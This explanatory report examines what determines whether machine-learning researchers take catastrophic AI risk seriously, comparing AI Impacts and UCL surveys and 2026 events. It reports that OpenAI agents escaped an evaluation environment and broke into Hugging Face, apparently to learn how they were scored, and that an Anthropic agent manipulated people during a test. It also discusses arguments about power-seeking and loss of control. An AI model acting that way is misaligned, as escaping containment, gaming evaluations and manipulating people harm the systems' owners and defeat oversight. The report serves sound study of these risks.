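# What determines whether machine-learning researchers take catastrophic AI risk seriously

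## What counts as taking catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Machine-learning researchers design algorithms, train models, run experiments, and publish the results, mostly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Some work at universities and others at companies, including the few frontier labs (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general models. Researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Survey teams have measured this disagreement since 2016, but explaining it is harder, partly because "taking the risk seriously" can mean several different things.

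### Why researchers' opinions carry weight

Governments ask these researchers for advice. The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in the UK, commissioned a series of reports on the state of the science. According to one of them, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. Governments do not always follow such advice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*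 (2026).

Employers have to care what researchers think of the risk because few people can train a frontier model, and a lab cannot easily replace those who leave. A forum proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would use that leverage by having researchers, rather than companies, pledge to pause under agreed conditions. Students learn from supervisors which problems are worth a thesis, so a professor's view of the risk can shape the work of students who have not yet formed their own.

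None of this makes researchers good forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest AI Impacts survey, warns that its respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Building a model takes knowledge of algorithms, data and hardware, but predicting its effects on the world also takes some knowledge of economics and politics, and practice at estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Researchers often learn within days whether a training method works, but they won't learn whether a forecast about 2050 was right in time for the correction to be useful.

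Researchers' record of predicting AI progress is not reassuring so far. In 2023 the survey's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Axios reported that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, well ahead of that schedule. People inside the labs have also misjudged the pace. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress had come as a surprise "again and again", no matter how often the predictions were updated.

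Many academics have also preferred not to forecast. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) traces this habit to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name for overpromising, after which researchers put rigorous results ahead of predictions. The University College London team that surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers therefore values their answers for what they reveal about the people closest to the technology and most able to steer it, rather than as predictions (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

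### The terms of the dispute

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some definitions, such as the one in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also include a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people and then ended would be catastrophic but not existential. A researcher who fears such a pandemic could therefore honestly give a very low answer to a survey question about extinction.

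Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from control, noting that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that developers might also keep an unaligned system under control with strong enough safety measures. AI safety research includes work on both alignment and control, and aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable.

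Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and by September 2026 its leaders were openly referring to AGI's arrival, Axios reported. The AI Impacts surveys use a much higher bar called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree on all the facts and just be using different definitions.

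Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term has no precise definition, and Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 whose members found that they first had to settle what they meant by it. For example, it is unclear whether the term covers cases where humans still carry out some of the steps, which already seems to be happening. In a small experiment, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. The resulting model was poor, which is unsurprising given the little computing power available. The experiment is better evidence that AI can carry out the routine steps than that it can invent a stronger successor.

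### The argument for catastrophe, and the doubts

The basic argument starts from the fact that labs are building agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so the goal they specify may be subtly wrong. Even if they specify it well, the system may learn a different goal in training, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats both failures as routes to losing control. The argument depends most on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and no interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek all three. If such a system is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off,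 and the loss of control could be permanent. Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to notice the problem, and competition would tempt labs to take less care over safety.

Doubters can dispute the basic argument at several points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies two requirements for the scenarios that people usually discuss: some systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, and some must actually use them that way. A researcher may deny that the capabilities are coming, since self-improvement might stop after modest gains. Another may accept the capabilities but see no good reason to expect that systems will turn them against their operators, or may trust monitoring and restricted access to contain any that do. Some doubters distrust the labs that warn of danger, because those labs profit from seeming powerful. Conitzer accepts some of that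 scepticism but wonders whether any company would market a product by how much damage it can do. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the effective altruism movement also object that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. This last objection is about priorities, so a researcher can hold it and still think the basic argument sound.

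Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that loss of control might involve, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the properties showed some positive signs, but no study scored high on whether its results would carry over from an artificial test to real use. The systems studied also dated from mid-2025 or earlier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident partly addresses the concern about artificial tests, but it was far from a permanent loss of control.

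### Four meanings of seriousness

The most common test is whether a researcher gives catastrophe a non-trivial probability. There is no agreed threshold, and even a small probability matters because the harm would be so large. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. The median answer to one of the AI Impacts extinction questions in 2023 was 5%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Others avoid numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. That phrase could mean 3% or 40%, so it is hard to compare with other estimates.

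Another test is whether the researcher ranks catastrophe above other worries, and the answer depends on which others. The University College London team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", so respondents could name deepfakes, job losses or any other harm from AI instead of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a researcher could sign it and still answer "deepfakes" to the open question. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, but they concede that the answers cannot show whether a respondent found a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

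Someone may also think that safety research deserves more effort. This depends on how much effort they believe is already going in, so a researcher who thinks the risk is small may still want more work on it if they believe almost none is being done. Researchers can also consider a problem important without thinking it should take priority now. Grace and colleagues showed survey respondents a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced system may do exactly what a person asks but not what the person meant. Most rated the problem very important or higher, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

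Finally, researchers can show that they take the risk seriously by acting on their concern. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the main phase of training a large model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Hubinger, speaking as the head of a research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger's work on alignment also seems to count as acting on that belief. Staying at a company is therefore only weak evidence that a researcher is unconcerned, even though resigning is good evidence of concern.

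Signing a statement requires less sacrifice than resigning and is harder to interpret. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of AI progress outrunning human understanding and control but never mentions extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which is partly a reason about other people's beliefs. Conversely, according to the pledge proposal, many AI researchers have concerns about the race but continue to advance the research anyway.

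Renata, an invented researcher, works at a large company on making language models cheaper to train. She puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, but she worries most about faked video in elections, because she has already seen it happen. She thinks governments should spend far more on safety research. She has signed no public letters about AI risk and has no plans to leave her job. She would count as concerned if judged by her probability estimate or her views on research funding, but not if judged by her greatest worry or by whether she had signed a letter. Her position is consistent, since a near-certain harm can reasonably trouble her more than an unlikely one, and she may believe that other people are better suited to safety work. One influence might therefore change her result on a single measure without affecting the others. For example, a friend's resignation could persuade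 her to sign a letter without changing her 5% estimate.

### Changing minds and selecting people

If one group of researchers is more worried than another, belonging to the group may have changed its members' minds, through what they read, whom they talked to or who paid them. Or worried people may have been more likely to join, and unworried people more likely to leave. This is a selection effect, in which the groups differ although neither changed anybody's mind.

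A public event on AI risk at Harvard University shows how easily self-selection can be mistaken for persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band before the event. If the organisers had polled people only afterwards and found a median of 50%, they might have credited the speakers. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably accounts for much of that gap, since people who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, although the paper also points to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

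A study of causes therefore needs at least to ask the same people before and after the event, course or article in question. It may also need a comparison group that missed it, because everyone's opinions can shift at once when a new model comes out or an accident makes the news. Random assignment is better still. If chance decides who reads an argument and who reads something else, prior worry cannot explain a later difference between the groups, provided they are large enough and few people drop out. But nobody can randomly assign researchers to employers or subfields, and a survey taken on a single date can show that concern goes along with a certain job but not which came first. The most useful data would follow the same people over years, recording their views before they join a lab or field, while they are there, and after they leave.

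## How have researchers' answers changed since 2016?

The AI Impacts surveys are the nearest thing to a long-term record of what AI researchers think, though they do not follow the same people from one wave to the next. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the organisers asked very similar questions of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar group one of those questions in 2019. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but on average they gave a lower chance of it turning out very badly.

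### One question in four surveys

All four surveys ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Grace and colleagues compare the results of all four, but only for 2022 and 2023 do they give means and the share of respondents who put at least 10% on "extremely bad".

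| Survey | Population | Respondents | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
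| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Each median is the middle answer for a single outcome, so a survey's five medians need not add up to 100%. In 2019 they added up to 75%. The medians for the three outcomes between the extremes were 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral and 10% for "on balance bad".

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues has the lowest median probability for extremely bad outcomes, 2%, but this is weak evidence that researchers were less worried that year. It is a single result from a different team, and about one in five of the people contacted took part (524 of 2,652). A difference in method could easily account for three percentage points.

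The clearest change since 2016 is that researchers have become less optimistic. Going by the medians, respondents in 2016 thought an extremely good outcome was four times as likely as an extremely bad one. In 2022, respondents thought it was only twice as likely, because the median probability of an extremely good outcome had halved while that of an extremely bad one had stayed the same. Respondents in 2022 also rated Stuart Russell's warning about AI doing what people ask rather than what they want as more important and more urgent than respondents had in 2016. More of them wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

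### Sooner, but with less risk

The organisers asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability for the arrival of HLMI, for example a 10% chance within eight years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and read off the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast moved only one year earlier over the first six years, then 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, while the year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

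These dates depend on how the question was worded. In 2023, half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, which put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, which put it 34 years away. Both figures were below the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the wording does not explain the shift. Grace and colleagues also found a statistically significant change among respondents who received fixed probabilities.

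The forecast for when machines will be able to do every occupation moved even more, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. In 2016 it had been 2136. Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with the 2016 survey, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later.

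Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Someone persuaded by the basic argument for catastrophe would expect worry to rise as the forecast dates for advanced AI move closer, because there is less time to make such systems safe.

If the researchers with the highest estimates lower them, the mean can fall while the median stays the same. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 43%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%. If the two highest answers fall to 10% and 28%, the median is still 5% but the mean is 9%.

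The steady median is also weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems, because people asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers like 5% and 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have risen to at least 10% if another 3% of respondents had done the same. In 2023, 58% gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so the median fell among the 20% who answered from 5% to just under 10%. Opinion could have shifted quite far in either direction without moving the median, so the change that needs explaining is the fall in the mean and in the share who gave at least 10%.

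### Possible explanations

The wording of the survey question partly explains how answers can stay flat while the danger comes closer. Respondents are asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to say how things would then turn out in the long run, so the arrival date need not affect their answer. Renata, the invented researcher with a 5% estimate of extinction, could bring her date for HLMI forward by 13 years and still answer 5%. But her estimate of the nearer-term risk would rise. If she gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance once it has arrived, then she implicitly accepts a 2.5% chance that the HLMI that leads to disaster is built by 2047. Under the 2022 forecast, that chance would not have reached 2.5% until 2060.

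This explains why the answers did not have to rise, but not why they fell. The 2022 and 2023 shares differed by ten percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, and if both groups were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be a little over two percentage points.

Missing answers might also explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. Only 559 of the 738 participants in the 2022 sample answered the risk question, so about a quarter of the answers are missing, compared with 3% in 2023. If the people who didn't answer were unusually unconcerned about AI, the 2022 figures were too high. But to bring the 2022 share with estimates of 10% or more down from 48% to 38%, only about 7% of the 179 missing people could have held such estimates.

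The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but the wider sample probably does not explain the whole drop from 48% to 38% in the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, and an earlier version of their paper also reports no notable effect of the wider sample on opinion. If half of the 2023 respondents came from the added venues and the share among the NeurIPS and ICML half was still 48%, the share in the other half would have to be 28% to produce the overall 38%. A gap of 20 points would hardly count as similar opinions.

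The researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML also change from year to year as new people enter the field. Newcomers would lower the overall level of concern if they were less worried, but in 2023 seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was.

In the months before the 2023 survey, two widely publicised open letters warned about advanced AI, and some researchers may have given lower risk estimates in reaction to what they saw as hype. If so, more of them should also have dismissed other people's fears. The surveys asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. The share answering "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" fell from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, which counts slightly against the backlash explanation.

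Researchers also did not become noticeably more confident that they could see inside AI systems. The 2023 survey asked whether users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. There is no 2022 figure for that question, but the 2023 answers do not suggest that researchers think they have solved the problem. Scientific American reported criticism that the surveys' wording encourages alarming answers. However, the risk question kept its wording in both years, so a constant bias could make both figures too high but would not explain why one is lower than the other.

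The data best fit a general shift away from extremes. The mean combined probability of the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, so respondents were putting more probability on the middle of the scale. The chatbots of 2023 may have made advanced AI easier to picture as an ordinary technology with ordinary benefits and harms, or the larger sample may have included more people with moderate opinions on everything. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, and both are compatible with expecting HLMI sooner.

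There is no good second measure of risk for 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the organisers also asked some respondents directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but the two versions of that question drew only 149 and 162 answers, giving each a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. In 2023 one of the same questions drew 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That is seven points above the 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes in the same survey, a bigger gap than the apparent five-point fall between the two surveys.

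### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In 2023 the organisers also asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Overall, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster, but four in five chose either the current speed or somewhat slower or faster progress.

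Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common practical objection to slowing down, which is that competitors or other countries would carry on. If respondents took the assumption seriously, fear of falling behind does not explain why so many preferred faster progress. Many presumably thought it would be better for the world. That also makes the puzzle less strange, because a researcher who welcomes faster progress has no particular reason to worry more when HLMI seems to be coming sooner.

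The question is limited because researchers may not want a government to enforce the rate of progress that makes them feel optimistic. Grace and colleagues also give no figures from earlier years, so there is no trend to report.

### Surveys since 2023

The October 2023 survey appears to be the latest in the AI Impacts series, and it predates most of the events that researchers now argue about. Other teams have surveyed AI researchers since then, but they asked different questions or sampled a different mix of people.

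In November 2026, the news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. The difference of at least 15 points may not reflect a change in opinion, because it is unknown who ran the newer survey, how many researchers answered, how the organisers found them and exactly what the question said.

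The two figures are hard to compare, even judging from the short summary alone. "Frontier" development covers only the most capable models, whereas the 2023 question covered all AI progress. The 2023 options also ended at "much slower", with no option to stop. Someone who builds small models for hospitals could have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023 and favoured a halt at the frontier in 2026 without having changed their mind. The 2026 respondents may also have selected themselves, as the audience at the Harvard event did. The November figure suggests that support for a slowdown is common in some group of AI researchers, but it is not evidence of a trend until the survey's design is known.

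The University College London survey is larger and better documented than any of the AI Impacts surveys. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that 3% of respondents in 2024 ranked existential risk as their top worry. This figure is a ranking rather than a probability, so it cannot be read as a fall from the 38% in 2023.

A more promising source is LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions on timelines and on AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Its frequent waves can show whether forecasts moved just after a particular event, which two surveys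 14 months apart cannot. However, LEAP's overall figures do not describe machine-learning researchers, because economists and professional forecasters answer alongside the AI scientists.

### Did ChatGPT change researchers' minds?

Several events between the second and third AI Impacts waves could explain the 13-year shift, and the surveys cannot separate their effects. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most obvious explanation, especially as the forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, despite GPT-3 and much other progress. But GPT-4, several rival chatbots and the two open letters also appeared between the two waves, and governments began to discuss regulation.

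Each wave of the survey asked researchers whether progress in their area of AI had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The rise from 2022 to 2023 was small, and forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier, so a sudden acceleration in most respondents' own areas probably does not explain why the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. A public demonstration of a single system that could write essays, answer questions and produce computer code is a better explanation, because it bears on general ability rather than on any one task.

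Researchers' estimates of risk did not visibly rise over the same months. ChatGPT or the letters may have worried some researchers while reassuring others, or the average estimates might have fallen further without them. Still, the best-documented leap in capabilities coincided with lower estimates of disaster, which counts against the view that such leaps automatically alarm AI researchers.

One possible reason is that most researchers did not connect capability with danger as the basic argument does. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. A researcher who doubts that AI systems will seek power may not grow much more afraid of them even as they become much more capable.

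### The automation of AI research

When the AI Impacts surveys began, AI systems that did AI research were hypothetical. The surveys described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself, making progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about even odds of being broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious about how quickly AI would surpass humans, giving a median 10% chance that it would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 60% within 30 years.

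In 2023, researchers forecast that it would take 12 years for AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper and 19 years for it to be able to research and write one. By late 2026, Conitzer found it very hard to name concrete tasks that AI researchers would confidently say were still a long way off.

Anthropic warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might be close and that AI labs, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American covered the warning under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A month later, over a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) identified the combination of self-improvement and misalignment as one of the signatories' central concerns. Misaligned behaviour might not show until a system has more autonomy or capability, and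 self-improvement would provide both. Researchers who gave even odds to a self-improvement feedback loop in 2023 could accept this reasoning without changing their general beliefs, as long as they concluded that the loop's starting condition was nearly met.

Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* explained their concern by pointing to AI capabilities they had seen develop. Dawn Song cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which showed that frontier agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the labs are very close to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These comments are consistent with automation having raised concern inside the labs. But the signatories are the people who were persuaded, so their comments cannot show how many colleagues saw the same results and were not concerned.

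### The break-in at Hugging Face

Accidents provide a different kind of evidence from capabilities, because they show systems doing things their developers did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Without setting out to harm people, the agents had pursued a narrow goal by means nobody had authorised, which is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

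Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the company's public account to the end of July. They note that an investigation in August found the incidents were much worse than the first announcements had implied. They also mention a similar case in which an Anthropic agent manipulated people during a test. They campaign against building superhuman AI and so have reason to stress such incidents, but the order of events matters whatever their motives, because anyone who reacted in July was reacting to a milder account than the one available in September.

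Several leading figures in the field said the break-in had affected them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", Axios reported. He imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. Paul Christiano's warning in September also suggests a change of mind, since Chivers described the risk as one Christiano "now" sees. However, Altman and Ball are not machine-learning researchers, and Christiano had worked on the danger for years, so their views are weak evidence of what the typical conference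 author thinks.

The Hugging Face break-in probably intensified a worry that was already spreading in the labs, rather than creating it. Huxiu called the break-in the trigger for *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that went online about a week later, and it very likely brought in some signatures. But about two weeks before the statement appeared, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led international body with the power to slow the industry, and Anthropic had issued its warning a month before that. The statement does not mention Hugging Face, and its argument rests on the automation of AI research and competition between companies. It had more than 1,100 verified names within about a day, so its organisers had probably begun collecting signatures in advance, perhaps before they knew of the break-in.

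The statement did not settle the argument even among the companies. On the day it drew wide attention, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, credits a series of incidents and researchers' warnings with moving self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. That greater public attention does not show that many experts have revised their estimates of the risk.

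Conitzer describes other academics outside the labs a few months after the break-in. When asked, some say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they otherwise seem to live as they did before. This is one professor's impression, and people who carry on as usual may still have considerable private worries. But the account resembles what happened in 2023, when researchers brought their forecasts forward by 13 years and gave lower odds of disaster.

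## How far do the answers depend on who replies and how the question is put?

Two large surveys seem to conflict on how many AI researchers fear a catastrophe, but both results could be accurate even if the same people had answered both, because they were asked different questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control.

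### How both results can be true

AI Impacts asked respondents for a probability, while UCL asked for their greatest worry. If Renata, the invented researcher who worries most about faked video, raised her estimate of extinction from 5% to 10%, she would join the 38% in the AI Impacts survey who gave at least 10%, but her answer to UCL would stay the same. The two results are consistent if about one in eleven people who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance also name it as their greatest worry.

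Answers to UCL's survey varied greatly with the format of the question. Respondents also saw a list of possible harms and could tick several. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, but only 8.8% of the free-text answers mentioned misinformation. If the same ratio held for existential risk, the 3.4% who wrote about it would correspond to about 30% ticking it on a list. The ratio may differ, but a low share in the free text is compatible with widespread concern.

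Respondents to the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues also ranked misinformation first among eleven scenarios, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. So if UCL had asked these researchers its question, probably few of them would have named extinction.

Most respondents to both surveys were hopeful overall. In UCL's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

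### How the two teams found their respondents

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| Population | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | Authors of arXiv papers in four AI categories, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Invitations | 18,459 working email addresses | 99,516 |
| Response | 2,778 people (15%) | 7,595 surveys started (7.6%), 5,318 completed, 4,260 analysed |
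| Payment | $50 | None |
| Main risk question | The probability of an outcome that the organisers named | The respondent's greatest worry, in their own words |

The UCL team drew its names from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers it chose had 165,226 authors, and it invited a random selection of them. arXiv is popular with researchers in companies and the public sector, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, but 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The sample also included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only use it.

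The team sorted the 3,718 free-text answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three. Ananya Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges on the RAI UK site that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

AI Impacts surveyed a narrower population and tried harder to get replies. In a pilot, it offered some people $50 and others nothing. The paid group replied much more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about risk.

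The organisers also varied the wording at random. Every respondent received the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, which produced the 38% figure. Each also received one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

- When the question was about future AI advances causing this at any time, 47% gave at least 10%.
- When it added "within the next 100 years", 41% did.
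- When it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, 51% did.

Respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question, so differences in who replied cannot explain the gaps between these three figures. The lower figure for the next 100 years is expected, because a disaster within a century is less likely than one at any time. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the version about loss of control should also have drawn lower estimates than the general one. Its figure was instead four points higher, though a gap that size could be due to chance in groups this large. The answers look more like rough impressions than careful calculations.

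### What the missing replies could hide

Most of the people invited to either survey never took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers criticisms of its survey and contrasts the survey's 15% response rate with UCL's 4%. But the 4% includes only people whose answers UCL analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. The rates for finished surveys are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. UCL's true rate may be slightly higher, because some of the author email addresses it used had probably stopped working since 2020.

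A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. Non-response bias arises only if the people who answer hold different views from those who do not. For the AI Impacts question on HLMI, the share of everyone invited who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance is:

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × the share among people who did not reply

If the people who did not reply think like those who did, 38% of the whole group would give at least 10%. If only a tenth of the non-respondents would, the share is about 14%, and if none of them would, it is about 6%.

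The lowest figure is possible only if every concerned researcher on the list replied, which is hardly believable. Even the 14% figure would require about 40% of concerned researchers to have replied, compared with 11% of the others. In a January 2024 discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano thought it implausible that concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, or even twice as likely, given that the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. A threefold difference would reduce the 38% to about 17%, and a twofold difference to about 23%.

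The UCL result is even more vulnerable to this problem. Its 3,718 answers came from fewer than 4% of the people invited, so about 26 researchers did not reply for each one who did. If a tenth of the nonrespondents would have named existential risk, the true share would be just under 10%, almost three times the published figure. There is no particular reason to expect that, but the survey data cannot rule it out. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely.

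### Who took part and who dropped out

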